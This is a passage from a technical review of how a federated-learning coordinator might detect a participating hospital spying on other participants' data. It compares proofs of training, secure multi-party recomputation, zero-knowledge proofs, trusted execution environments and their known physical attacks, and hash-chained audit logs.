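Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to the A100 graphics processor in *SAGE*. Their checking program occupies all of the chip's computing units and as much of its fastest memory as possible, so any other work on the chip should cause a measurable delay. This comes closer to detecting hidden extra computation than a gradient challenge does. But the computer that measures the time must be in the same machine as the chip, where Ivanov and colleagues protect it with a trusted execution environment.

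Their method also covers only the chip it tests. Hospital A could pass every check on that chip and run the attack on a second computer, if it could copy the global model there.

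## Does proof that training was done correctly rule out hidden extra work?

Kuehne-Schlinkert's challenge tests hospital A on a computation that the coordinator invents for the purpose, so the hospital can answer correctly and then do something else in its actual training. A proof of training uses cryptography or recomputation to provide evidence that hospital A's update of +0.4 came from the prescribed steps of the actual training. Kuehne-Schlinkert is only partly right to suggest that such a proof would also catch the attackers that the challenge missed because they answered on an untouched copy of the model.

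### Two different claims

The coordinator wants to know whether hospital A produced its update by following the prescribed steps on its agreed data. It also wants to know whether the hospital computed anything else with the model, which requires different evidence.

For the first claim, the hospital commits to its data $D$ before training. This means publishing a short string $c$, usually a hash, that fixes the data without revealing them. If the hospital later changes a record, the data no longer match the string. The hospital then has to show that it holds some data $D$ for which

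$$c = \text{Commit}(D) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta = \text{Train}(w_t, D)$$

where $w_t$ is the global model and $\Delta$ the update. A passive attacker trained as agreed, so it holds such data and can prove the claim as easily as an honest hospital can.

The second claim is about everything done with $w_t$ after the hospital receives it, on any machine and at any later time. The two equations do not constrain any of this.

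Researchers have worked on the first claim. *A* *Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes the aim as checking that an updated model came from the declared training workflow and the committed dataset. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 13 systems for verifiable collaborative training and found four kinds of claim that a participant might have to prove:

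- it used the data it had committed to
- it followed the prescribed training steps
- its update stays within set limits
- its evidence belongs to the current round and is not a copy from an earlier one

None of the four is that the participant did nothing else.

### Repeating part of the training

The simplest way to check training is to repeat some of it. In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves the model at intervals, and a verifier repeats the training steps in some of those intervals, starting from the saved model.

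In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, the scientist divides the run into segments and records the model at the start and end of each one, along with the batches used. After each pass through the data, the scientist hashes these records into one short string and publishes it. The verifier then picks segments to check at random, using a number that did not exist when the string was published, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The scientist therefore cannot predict which segments will be checked and fake only the others.

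The verifier needs more computing time to be more certain that the training was done correctly. Suppose a round has 240 training steps, divided into 24 segments of ten. Checking three segments means repeating an eighth of the training, and gives a one in eight chance of catching a single false segment.

The saved models also take up space. Each copy of Kuehne-Schlinkert's network of 26.3 million parameters occupies about 105 MB, and the 24 segments would need 25 copies, or 2.6 GB per round. *OVIG* (2026), a similar method, lets the operator choose the interval between saved models. A shorter interval allows finer checking but produces more evidence to store.

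*Verde* (2025) saves work by recomputing only when trainers running the same program disagree. They find the first saved model that differs, rerun that interval with more closely spaced saves, and repeat this until they reach a single step. With $N$ saved models at each level, the reruns amount to

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

of the original training, or about 11% for $N = 10$. But this needs a second trainer with the same data, and nobody else has hospital A's records. *SciCheck*'s verifier would need them too. A hospital that could hand over its records for checking would hardly need collaborative training.

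### Recomputing on records that nobody can read

*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate with numbers that none of them can read. Suppose hospital A wants to hide the number 12 from a committee of three. It sends the members 45, 88 and 79, one each, which add up to 212, or 12 modulo 100. Any two of these shares look random. To add two hidden numbers, each member adds its shares of them. Multiplication requires the members to exchange messages, which is one reason the method is slow.

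OPFL uses such a committee to repeat a sample of the participants' training:

1. Before training starts, each hospital hashes its training records, mixing a secret random number into each so that nobody can guess a record from its hash. It combines the hashes into one public string and pays a deposit. The training settings are public too, including how the program makes its random choices.
2. In each round, the hospital computes its gradient and publishes a commitment to it. It then sends the gradient to the committee in shares.
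3. The committee checks every gradient against its commitment.
4. A random draw then selects some gradients for an audit. For these, the hospital also sends shares of the records it used. The committee checks that they belong to the committed data and recomputes the gradient.
5. If the two gradients are close enough, the hospital's gradient goes into the average. If they are not, the committee discards it and the hospital faces a penalty, which comes out of its deposit.

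The committee passes on the same shares it checked, so hospital A cannot submit one gradient for the audit and another for the average. Nobody outside the hospital can read the gradient or the records unless enough committee members collude to combine their shares. A group of hospitals can therefore both hide updates and check them.

The committee represents numbers differently from a graphics processor, so even honest gradients don't match exactly, and the audit needs limits on how far they can differ. To set these limits, Su and colleagues ran 100 honest steps both ways. For each step, they recorded the size of the differences at 21 percentiles, from the 2nd to the 98th, along with the largest difference. Each limit is the highest value from the 100 steps, multiplied by a safety factor between 3 and 6, and an audited gradient has to stay within all of them. When the limits for one language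 model were based on only 20 steps, they were too tight and rejected 32.4% of honest steps on longer texts. With 100 steps, they rejected none, even on a second type of graphics processor.

### What the zeros mean

Su and colleagues tested OPFL on LeNet, an image classifier with 431,000 parameters, and on two language models, BERT-Base (110 million) and Qwen3 (600 million). For the language models, they trained only a small set of parameters added to the last two layers, so the tests don't show whether a committee could check the training of a whole language model.

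OPFL was tested on 2,000 training steps for each model, with a fifth of the steps falsified. Some of the false gradients were old ones sent again, and others were reversed, enlarged or computed with the wrong labels. None of the attacks succeeded, and OPFL rejected no correct gradients.

In a harder test, the attacker knew the limits and searched for an altered gradient that would pass the audit and still make the model misclassify a record. The attacker failed in all 200 attempts per model at every attack strength. Checks that only limit the size of an update, or its distance from a reference, did much worse. On LeNet, between 89.5% and 99.5% of attacks got past them at the most successful attack strength.

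These are good results against sabotage, but a participant spying on others doesn't need to make the model misclassify anything. The smallest alteration tested was 1% of the gradient's size. It caused no misclassifications even without a check, so getting none with OPFL doesn't show whether OPFL stops alterations that small. An alteration small enough to pass the check might still make other participants' data leak a little more, which Su and colleagues did not test.

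OPFL also audited every step in these experiments, but in normal use it audits only a sample, and a false gradient outside the sample enters the average unchecked.

### One audit in a hundred

Sampling also accounts for most of OPFL's reported speed. Su and colleagues estimated the running time for five participants training an even smaller LeNet, with 61,700 parameters, for 1,000 rounds. In each round, each participant took one training step on a single record.

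| Method | Share of gradients checked | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | All | 12,190 seconds |
| Recomputing everything in the committee | All | 1,920 seconds |
| OPFL | 1% | 19.49 seconds |

OPFL is 98.6 times faster than full recomputation, about as expected from doing a hundredth of the work. It is 625.5 times faster than the zero-knowledge method, but full recomputation is itself about six times faster than that method. Su and colleagues extrapolated the zero-knowledge figure from another paper that used different hardware, and they left out communication and the overhead of the commitments. They present the numbers as a cost analysis, not a strict speed comparison.

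Full recomputation works out to about 0.4 seconds for one gradient from one record. A hospital would train on larger batches, and its model might have thousands of times as many parameters.

The price of sampling is that some false updates get through. If the committee audits each round independently with probability $p$, and hospital A falsifies its update in $m$ rounds, the committee catches it with probability

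$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

For 100 false rounds and an audit rate of 1%, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

| What hospital A does | 1% audited | 5% audited | 10% audited | All audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifies 1 round | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Falsifies 10 rounds | 10% | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| Falsifies 100 rounds | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Attacks passively in every round | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

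The table assumes that an audit always recognises a false update. The last row is zero because a passive attacker sends no false update. The committee recomputes hospital A's gradient from hospital A's real records and gets the same answer, apart from the usual rounding. The attacker could still lose its deposit through a false rejection, but only as often as an honest hospital would.

A careless attacker might do worse, because an audit repeats the prescribed random choices and could expose attack code that had disturbed them.

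Su and colleagues rely on the deposit to deter participants that might otherwise risk a 1% audit rate. If a participant skips 100 of its 1,000 rounds to save computing, a deposit worth 1.11 times the saved computing is enough to make cheating unprofitable at an audit rate of 10%. At 1%, the deposit has to be worth 1.76 times the saved computing. But a spy wants data, and Su and colleagues concede that gains other than saved computing are hard to quantify. By their formula, if the other hospitals' data were worth a thousand times as much to hospital A as the saved computing, the deposit would have to be a thousand times larger.

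### Proving the training without repeating it

With a zero-knowledge proof, hospital A can convince the coordinator that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and nobody has to repeat the training. The hospital first turns its training into equations. In the model with one parameter $w$, the gradient for a patient with dose $x$ and test result $y$ was $(wx - y)x$. This becomes

$$u = w \cdot x, \qquad v = u - y, \qquad g = v \cdot x$$

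For $w = 10.3$, $x = 2$ and $y = 20$, the hidden steps are $u = 20.6$ and $v = 0.6$, and the gradient is $g = 1.2$. The proof shows that the hospital knows values for $x$, $y$, $u$ and $v$ that satisfy all three equations and match its commitments. If the hospital sent 2.0 instead, no such values would exist, and it would have a negligible chance of producing a convincing proof.

These proofs require a lot of computation because they need equations for every operation in every step of training a neural network. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a finished model because it runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and it often involves random choices.

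*Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof designed for collaborative training that covers both the participants' local steps and the coordinator's averaging. For LeNet, the proof for one round takes roughly 150 seconds to produce and occupies 70 kB. Hospitals that train one round per hour could tolerate that, but LeNet is a very small model.

Proving time rises quickly for larger networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, a round of 240 steps would take 60 hours to prove. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques.

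They instead prove how well a finished model performs. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's error on them without revealing the model. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The proof is fast because it doesn't cover training, so the trainer could have produced the model in any way. It therefore detects spying no better than an accuracy check, which a curious participant normally passes.

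Rizzini and colleagues found similar substitutes elsewhere. Some systems prove only that an update's numbers lie within limits, but anyone can make up such numbers without training. Six of the 13 systems address correct local training in some form. Rizzini and colleagues gave this claim one point out of five for ease of implementation, the lowest score of any claim they rated.

*ZKSL* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the zero-knowledge method in Su and colleagues' comparison, reduces the delay by proving a network's layers in parallel and letting training run ahead of the proofs. If a proof later fails, the parties go back to an earlier round. The method is for vertical federated learning. Zheng and colleagues explicitly leave attacks that infer private data out of scope and assume that other defences deal with them.

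Kuehne-Schlinkert points to TMT-FL, a 2025 system by Wang and colleagues for training with malicious participants. It uses a zk-SNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check, to prove that a participant's update came from honest training steps. This is again the first claim, so the proof would expose hospital A for sending +0.7 instead of +0.4, but not for studying the model and sending +0.4.

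### Active attacks that a proof would stop

A coordinator that inspects updates has to guess what honest training at hospital A would have produced. A proof of training avoids this by comparing hospital A's update with its own data. It is also fairer to unusual participants such as hospital F, the children's hospital. Hospital F's honest update of 1.2 looked more suspicious than the attacker's 0.7, but it would pass because it follows from the hospital's patient data.

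Several of the active attacks depend on a forbidden training step. Nasr and colleagues' gradient ascent raises the model's error where the prescribed steps would lower it. Melis and colleagues' attacker also trains for an objective the coordinator did not prescribe. A proof covering every step would expose both attacks. It would also expose the attacker that adds a disturbance to its finished update, which Kuehne-Schlinkert's challenge could not detect.

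The attacker described by Hitaj and colleagues follows the prescribed steps but trains on mislabelled images that it generates during training. Under OPFL, each participant commits to its data before training begins. The generated images depend on later versions of the global model, so they cannot be among the committed records. This protection would weaken if the group let hospitals add new patients' records during training, because the attacker could then commit to its latest generated images as new records.

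### Honest training on false records

None of these methods shows that the committed records are true. Suppose hospital A commits to a false record in which the patient with a dose of 2 had a test result of 30 instead of 20. The gradient is then (20.6 − 30) × 2 = −18.8, which pushes the parameter in the wrong direction. But it is the correct gradient for the committed record, so the hospital passes a recomputation and can produce a valid zero-knowledge proof.

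The same applies to labels. OPFL detected every gradient that Su and colleagues computed with swapped labels, because those labels differed from the committed ones. A participant that committed to the wrong labels at the start would have passed. Su and colleagues state that OPFL does not prevent data poisoning.

A spy could use this loophole to imitate some of the attacks that a proof is supposed to stop. Training on a record with the wrong label raises the model's error on the correct label, which is roughly what gradient ascent does. Hospital A could therefore commit to mislabelled copies of the records it wants to investigate, train as prescribed, and watch whether another participant's training lowers that error again. This would probably work less well than gradient ascent, because the hospital would have to choose its targets in advance and could not adjust the attack from round to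 round, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

To close the loophole, someone has to vouch for the records. Bontekoe and colleagues add a trusted auditor, and Zheng and colleagues assume that the data went through a trusted process before the commitment. An auditor could expose invented patients by comparing hospital A's committed records with its patient files, but this requires access to the files that the hospital joined the group to avoid sharing.

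### The untouched copy again

Kuehne-Schlinkert argues that only a proof of training can catch an attacker that answers the challenge on an untouched copy, because the proof constrains what the participant computed. But it constrains only the computation that led to the update, so its effect depends on what the attacker does with the second copy.

If hospital A alters the second copy and derives its update from it, the update is false. A proof of training would expose this, which the challenge could not do. But if hospital A trains honestly on the first copy, sends the resulting update and analyses the second copy, the proof is still valid. A more detailed proof for the first copy would not help, because the attack does not change that copy.

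A proof of training therefore pushes attackers towards passive attacks, and this can reduce what they learn. Gradient ascent clearly beat passive membership inference in *Find a Scapegoat*, and Al Mamun and colleagues' attacker needed altered updates to extract nearly all of its secrets from language models. A proof would prevent that extraction if the extraction depends on forbidden training steps, but not if the attacker can get the same effect by choosing its training texts. Passive attacks that don't need altered updates, such as Shrikanth and colleagues' recovery of whole sentences, would work as well as before.

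Kuehne-Schlinkert also counts a proof of training as evidence of a participant's total computing, but the proof establishes only a minimum. If hospital A proves that it ran 240 training steps, it may still have done ten times that much computing. To rule out hidden work, the coordinator would need a maximum, which means accounting for every machine that could hold a copy of the model.

Zero-knowledge proofs could even make extra work harder to notice. A hospital that spends 150 seconds per round producing a proof has a good reason to own powerful hardware and keep it busy, and some of Shrikanth and colleagues' attacks took less time than that.

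The coordinator could instead try to keep the participant from making a second copy. In OPFL, the committee works on hidden records, but every participant still receives the global model in readable form. If the hospital's staff could not read the model, they would have nothing to analyse, and a proof that the protected copy was used correctly would be much stronger evidence against hidden extra work. Trusted execution environments are meant to keep the model unreadable to staff.

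## Can trusted hardware stop a participant from using the model for anything else?

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, could keep hospital A's staff from reading the global model while the hospital trains it. Google's keyboard system has its TEEs on servers, away from the participants. Hiding the model is harder when a hospital trains on its own machines, because the hospital owns the hardware that has to hide the model from its staff.

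### How the coordinator releases the model

Older TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that in both cases the processor blocks other software from the protected memory, and in many designs also encrypts it.

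The coordinator can't see any of this from a distance. Hospital A might claim to be using a TEE while running a different program on an ordinary computer. Remote attestation lets the coordinator check before it hands over the model:

1. When the training program starts inside the TEE, the processor computes a hash of its code, called a measurement. Changing a single line of the program would change the hash.
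2. The processor puts the hash in a report, together with a random number that the coordinator has just sent and a public key that the program has just created. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret in the chip.
3. The coordinator checks the signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to the chip's manufacturer. It also checks that the hash matches the agreed program and that the random number is the current one, since an old report would contain an old number.
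4. The coordinator encrypts the global model. It then encrypts the model's key with the public key from the report, so that only the program in the TEE can recover it.
5. The program decrypts the model inside the TEE, trains it on the hospital's records, encrypts the update and sends it back.

In a toy version, the coordinator hides each model by adding a different secret number. It sends the first model, 10.0, as 57.5 (adding 47.5) and the next one, 10.3, as 98.5 (adding 88.2). If Hospital A subtracts one from the other, it gets 41.0 instead of the true difference of 0.3. The program in the TEE has both secret numbers, so it can train on the real parameter.

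### Recording the training without hiding the model

A group can also use a TEE for the more modest purpose of showing that the prescribed training ran. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, Sentinel. The training runs in ordinary memory, while a small recorder runs inside Arm's TrustZone, a TEE common in phones and small devices. The recorder logs the order in which parts of the program run and any changes to the settings, training records, parameters and gradients. At the end of the round, it signs this log together with the update and the coordinator's challenge for that round. The coordinator leaves out any update whose log doesn't match proper training.

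Zhang and colleagues tested Sentinel with 100 participants on two sets of pictures. The attackers tried to make the model misclassify any picture containing a certain trigger. Some diverted the program to a malicious training routine, and others replaced honest updates with false ones. The attacks worked on between 8% and 71% of such pictures with plain averaging and on none with Sentinel. On a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, the recording slowed training by about 9 to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%.

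These attackers were outsiders who had broken into a participant's device through flaws in its software. Zhang and colleagues trust the privileged software that enforces the recording, but hospital A controls that software on its own machine. Sentinel also makes the training records read-only once the program has loaded them, which would expose later changes but not records that were false from the start.

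None of this stops a passive attack, because the global model is in ordinary memory, where hospital A can copy it. A cryptographic proof of training doesn't prevent that copying either.

### What it takes to keep the model secret

To block passive analysis, the TEE has to hide the global model from the machine's owner. This requires four things:

- The coordinator encrypts every global model and releases the key only to the attested program.
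- The program encrypts each update before it leaves the TEE.
- Nobody gives any participant a readable copy of an intermediate model.
- The group withholds the final model, or lets participants use it only by sending it queries.

Encrypting the update may seem unnecessary, since it comes from the hospital's own records. But the model is easy to work out from it in the one-parameter example, where the gradient is $(wx - y)x$. Hospital A knows that its patient had a dose of 2 and a test result of 20. If it can read the gradient, 1.2, it only has to solve

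$$(2w - 20) \times 2 = 1.2$$

to find that $w$ is 10.3. A large network is much harder to solve for, but readable updates from known records could still reveal a good deal about it.

Other output from the program can leak information in the same way. Training software often tests each new global model on the participant's own records. If the software displayed the model's error on each record, hospital A could add records of interest to the test and use their errors for membership inference.

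The condition on intermediate models must hold for every participant, because a single one without a TEE is enough to defeat the arrangement. If hospital D has no TEE, it receives the model in readable form and can pass a copy to hospital A.

The final model is the hardest part to restrict, because the hospitals joined the group to get it. With a query service, a doctor could send in a patient's measurements and receive a diagnosis while the parameters stayed in the TEE. That would stop attacks that compute gradients on the final model, but not Hu and colleagues' prompting attack, which needs only the model's outputs. However, the attacker would have to send a million suspicious prompts to somebody else's server, where they could show up in the logs.

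Hiding the earlier models still has some benefit if the group hands out the final one. Melis et al., Wilson et al. and Shrikanth et al. all relied on the change from one global model to the next. If the starting model was public, hospital A could subtract it from the final one, but the difference would blend the updates from every round. Membership inference, however, also works on a finished model.

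| What hospital A does | If the TEE only records the training | If the TEE also keeps the model secret |
|---|---|---|
| Alters its finished update | The coordinator can reject the update | The hospital has no readable update to alter |
| Trains on false records | No detection | No detection, but the hospital can't see how the next model responds |
| Analyses successive global models | No detection | The hospital has nothing readable to analyse |
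| Queries the final model | No detection if it has its own copy | Possible if the group allows queries, but the service's operator can see them |

The right-hand column assumes that the hardware works as intended and the group meets all four conditions. Keeping the model secret also gives the coordinator most of what the recorder would provide, because only the prescribed program receives the key.

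### From single layers to whole machines

In *PPFL*, Mo, Haddadi and colleagues (2021) tried to hide the model from honest-but-curious owners of phones and similar devices. Their work is now outdated, mainly because the TEEs of the time had so little protected memory. One board they mention had 16 MiB, while a modest image classifier such as ResNet-18 takes up about 43 MB.

Mo and colleagues therefore trained the network one layer at a time. Each layer stayed inside the participants' TEEs until it stopped improving, and then training moved on to the next. The owner never saw successive versions of a layer, and in their tests reconstruction, property inference and membership inference attacks did no better than guessing. Training all the layers took at least three times as long as ordinary collaborative training. Training only the first few layers gave a comparable model and used up to about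 15% more processor time and 21% more energy.

Once a layer has finished training and leaves the TEE, it carries a risk of membership inference. Mo and colleagues suggest keeping the last layer inside permanently, since it reveals the most about who was in the training data.

Other early designs hid only part of the model. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy via Stateful Proofs* (2024) describes one called Pelta, which keeps critical parameters in the participant's TEE so that a malicious participant has only a partial model. Pelta was meant to make it harder to design inputs that fool the model. Partial hiding is a weak defence against spying because different attacks use different layers. Reconstruction works well on the early layers, and membership inference works well on the last.

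Protected virtual machines removed the memory problem, but Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024) point out in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* that the attestation report for such a machine usually covers only the firmware that starts it. The machine's owner can then log in, install software or copy files without changing the report. If hospital A administers its own protected virtual machine, a cloud provider can't read the global model, but the hospital still can.

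CITADEL++, a system built by Chen and colleagues, closes this gap. At start-up, each component checks the hash of the next one before loading it, so the report effectively covers the whole system. Chen and colleagues also removed the remote login, so nobody, including the company that operates the service, can enter the virtual machine once it is running.

CITADEL++ is for a company that wants to train its model on several hospitals' records. The hospitals encrypt their records and upload them to a cloud provider. A key service, which runs in its own TEE, attests the training programs, gives them the keys and then discards its copies. The programs decrypt the records and the model inside their TEEs, compute gradients, add noise to them and exchange them in encrypted form. The company's training code might be written to leak data, so it runs in a sandbox without network access.

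CITADEL++ makes the stronger use of a trusted execution environment (TEE), in which the hospitals never receive the model. Its sandbox added 3.6% to the time for each training step for one language model, and 44.3% for a tiny network with the same batch size, because fixed overhead takes up more of a short step. But CITADEL++ runs on a cloud provider's machines, so it hasn't shown that a TEE can stop a hospital from reading the model on a machine the hospital holds.

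### Hardware that protects the other side

Many designs put the TEE at the coordinator to stop the coordinator from reading individual updates or combining them wrongly. In *DIST-FL* (2026), for example, several servers combine encrypted updates inside SGX. They send the global model to the participants as usual, and hospital A needs only that model for a passive attack.

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) uses "client auditing" to mean that participants audit the server, not that they are audited themselves. A TEE on the server produces proofs of what the server has done, and a random selection of participants checks them in each round. Because the server can't predict who will be chosen, it would have only a tiny chance, for example one in a hundred million, of getting a false proof accepted, even with accomplices among the participants.

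*LATTEO* (Kumar, Panwar and colleagues, 2025) also protects the servers that combine updates, in a setting where the servers don't wait for every participant to reply. A new global model may then include only one participant's latest update, which anyone can isolate by subtracting the old model from the new one. The participants check the servers' TEEs but have none of their own, so LATTEO neither proves that participants trained correctly nor hides the model from them.

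Kumar and colleagues consider a curious participant that attacks saved models after training. Their defense has each participant disguise its update by mixing in gradients from unrelated data, and it doesn't use trusted hardware. In their tests, this reduced the similarity between reconstructed and real images by 85%, while the model stayed within 1% of its normal performance.

### Time and graphics processors

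Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, measured how much time the protection adds with one coordinator and three participants, each on its own server. They trained two image classifiers for 100 rounds. Casella used newer servers for TDX than for SGX, so each protected run should be compared with the unprotected run on the same type of server. The protected runs timed below also used encrypted connections.

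| Protection and task | Unprotected | Protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 26 min | 23% |
| TDX, MobileNetV3-Small on MNIST | 53 min | 1 h 18 min | 47% |
| SGX, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2 h 1 min | 3 h 53 min | 93% |
| SGX, MobileNetV3-Small on MNIST | 1 h 40 min | 2 h 53 min | 73% |

In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, TDX with encrypted connections increased training time by 13 to 25%, which hospitals that train overnight would hardly notice. The increase in the sixth was much larger, at 47%, and is the basis for Casella's summary that training with TDX takes at most 1.5 times as long as normal.

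However, the faster option, TDX, gives less protection against the hospital. With SGX, only the protected program can read the model. With TDX, Casella notes, the group also has to trust the operating system inside the virtual machine, every application on it and its administrators. To hide the model from hospital A, the group would have to lock those administrators out, as Chen and colleagues did. Casella's tests didn't include this step, so they measure only the overhead of running a protected virtual machine, without that of keeping the model secret from the hospital.

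Larger models need graphics processors. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that a TEE confined to the main processor can use a graphics processor but can't protect the data in that processor's own memory. NVIDIA added protection for this memory with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a mode in which each protected virtual machine gets one graphics processor and the data passing between them are encrypted.

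Chen and colleagues trained a language model this way. Computing the gradients took 94% less time on a protected H100 than on 12 protected processor cores. That is a good reason to want the H100, but it isn't a measure of how much the protection slows the chip down, because they didn't compare it with an unprotected H100.

### When the suspect owns the machine

The coordinator believes an attestation report only because the manufacturer vouches for the key used to sign it. According to Sakurai, the manufacturer knows that key or the secret behind it. A dishonest manufacturer, or someone who had stolen its secrets, could therefore vouch for a TEE that doesn't exist. Outsiders also find it hard to check the hardware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a system that runs existing AI programs unchanged but is proprietary, with few detailed specifications for researchers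 to examine.

A valid report also doesn't show where the machine is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert an attested connection, so that the sender checks a genuine TEE but encrypts its data for a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). In collaborative training, the data at risk would include the global model.

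The most serious problem for a hospital group is physical access. Several research teams showed in 2025 and 2026 that someone who can reach the hardware inside a server can defeat the protection of current Intel and AMD TEEs and, on some of them, forge attestation reports. Sakurai and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, describe these attacks.

The manufacturers don't dispute that such attacks work. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) responds to one of them by repeating that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. AMD did release updates for another flaw that requires physical access, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes them as an extra precaution. As of 2026, Sakurai thinks it unrealistic to wait for new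 hardware that solves the underlying problem.

The manufacturers' position makes sense for a cloud provider, whose customers rely on locked buildings and guards to keep attackers away from the servers. But Hospital A controls access to its own server room, so locks and guards wouldn't keep it away from the hardware. KU Leuven (2025), the university behind one of the attacks, says an attacker can carry it out without leaving a trace. If the hospital could forge reports, the coordinator would send the model's key to a program of the hospital's choosing, and the hospital could then run any passive attack as before.

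A protected graphics processor has the same problem, because its attestation depends on the protected virtual machine on the main processor. SecurityWeek quotes researchers who carried out one of the physical attacks as saying that they also broke this attestation.

A participant that controls the host system can also threaten the hardware's protections. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers two attacks from November 2026 that expose data in AMD's protected virtual machines. One of the attacks can also forge attestation reports. A hospital that runs protected virtual machines on its own server is the host, as the rogue cloud providers in the headline are.

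A TEE at hospital A would still make spying harder, because someone would have to break into protected hardware. That takes specialist skill, and the hospital could hardly explain it as an accident. This may deter a curious researcher on its staff, but it is weaker protection against an institution that has decided to get the data.

The group could instead train on machines that no participant can touch. Sakurai's proposal would help the coordinator check this. An organisation, such as a cloud provider, signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its chips, and the coordinator compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. It wouldn't help if the machine were on hospital A's premises, since it would only confirm that the suspect owns the machine.

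CITADEL++ already works on a cloud provider's machines. With this approach, the hospitals would have to send their records off-site in encrypted form, and many hospitals join collaborative training to avoid sending records out. They would also depend on the cloud provider to keep everyone, including its own staff, away from the hardware.

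## What can audit logs and usage records show?

A trusted execution environment should keep hospital A from reading the global model. A log is a more modest safeguard, since it leaves the hospital able to read the model but lets somebody check afterwards what it did. A log's value as evidence depends on who writes it, who could alter it, and which events it covers. Hospital A can't alter the coordinator's log, but that log covers only what passes between the two of them. The hospital's own machines could record far more, but the hospital controls them and could alter their logs.

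### What the training software writes down

Flower, a framework for collaborative training, has an audit log in its enterprise version. According to Flower's *Configure Audit Logging*, the coordinator's software writes a line when a user logs in or starts a run, and when a participant's machine connects, fetches a message or delivers one. Each line includes the time, the account and the network address. The log might show that hospital A fetched the global model at 10:27 and sent its update at 11:15. The coordinator already knows both times from the transcript, and the lines would be the same whether or not the hospital ran an attack on its own machine.

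NVIDIA's framework, FLARE, keeps logs on both the coordinator's server and the participants' machines. NVIDIA's *Auditing* describes two files in each place, which contain users' commands and the main events of each training job. A typical line on a participant's machine has an event number, the time, the job, the task and the words "received task from server", along with the number of the matching event on the server. An auditor can therefore compare the two sets of logs, and might notice if hospital A had deleted a line about a message that appears in the coordinator's log.

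A participant can copy a model file without involving the server. NVIDIA's example training script receives the model's parameters as an ordinary variable, so one more line of code could save them to a second file. FLARE adds a line to its log only when a program calls the log's own writing function, which saving a file doesn't do. Neither the copy nor any analysis of it would appear in the log.

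A participant can also easily edit its own log. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.fuel.sec.audit* (2021) adds each entry as plain text to a local file, without a signature or any other protection. Whoever runs the job can download the participants' job logs, but the participants may have edited them by then. NVIDIA explains that FLARE deliberately leaves each site in full control of its own security, and many hospitals would probably refuse to join on other terms. If the parties trust one another's administrators, the log is useful for finding out why a job failed or who started it.

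The hospital's operating system can record more, including which programs start and which files they open. These records could reveal that the model file was copied. But the hospital's administrators decide whether to turn this logging on and how long to keep the logs. The training program also has to open the model file for legitimate reasons, so if the attack code runs inside that program, the log may show only one ordinary file opening.

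### A chain of four entries

The group can at least make it hard for a participant to rewrite its log later by using a hash chain. The software hashes each new entry together with the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.

A toy rule can stand in for a real hash function. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a code number for the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0. Suppose hospital A's log has four entries for one round.

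| Entry | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the global model | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Started training | 35 | 7 × 12 + 35 = 119 | 19 |
| Copied the model to another server | 46 | 7 × 19 + 46 = 179 | 79 |
| Sent the update | 21 | 7 × 79 + 21 = 574 | 74 |

At the end of the round, the hospital sends the last hash, 74, to the coordinator. A month later, somebody at the hospital deletes the entry about the copy. An auditor who recalculates the chain now gets 7 × 19 + 21 = 154, or 54, and knows that the log has changed. With the toy rule, the hospital could hide the deletion by changing the last entry's code to 41, which gives 74 again. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement entry that gives the same hash.

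Now suppose the hospital's software never recorded the copy. The log has three entries from the beginning, the hospital sends 54, and the auditor calculates 54. The match shows that nobody has changed the log since the hospital sent the hash, but not that the log was complete or true then. If the hospital hadn't sent the hash to anyone, the match wouldn't even show that the log was unchanged, because the hospital could recalculate the whole chain after every edit.

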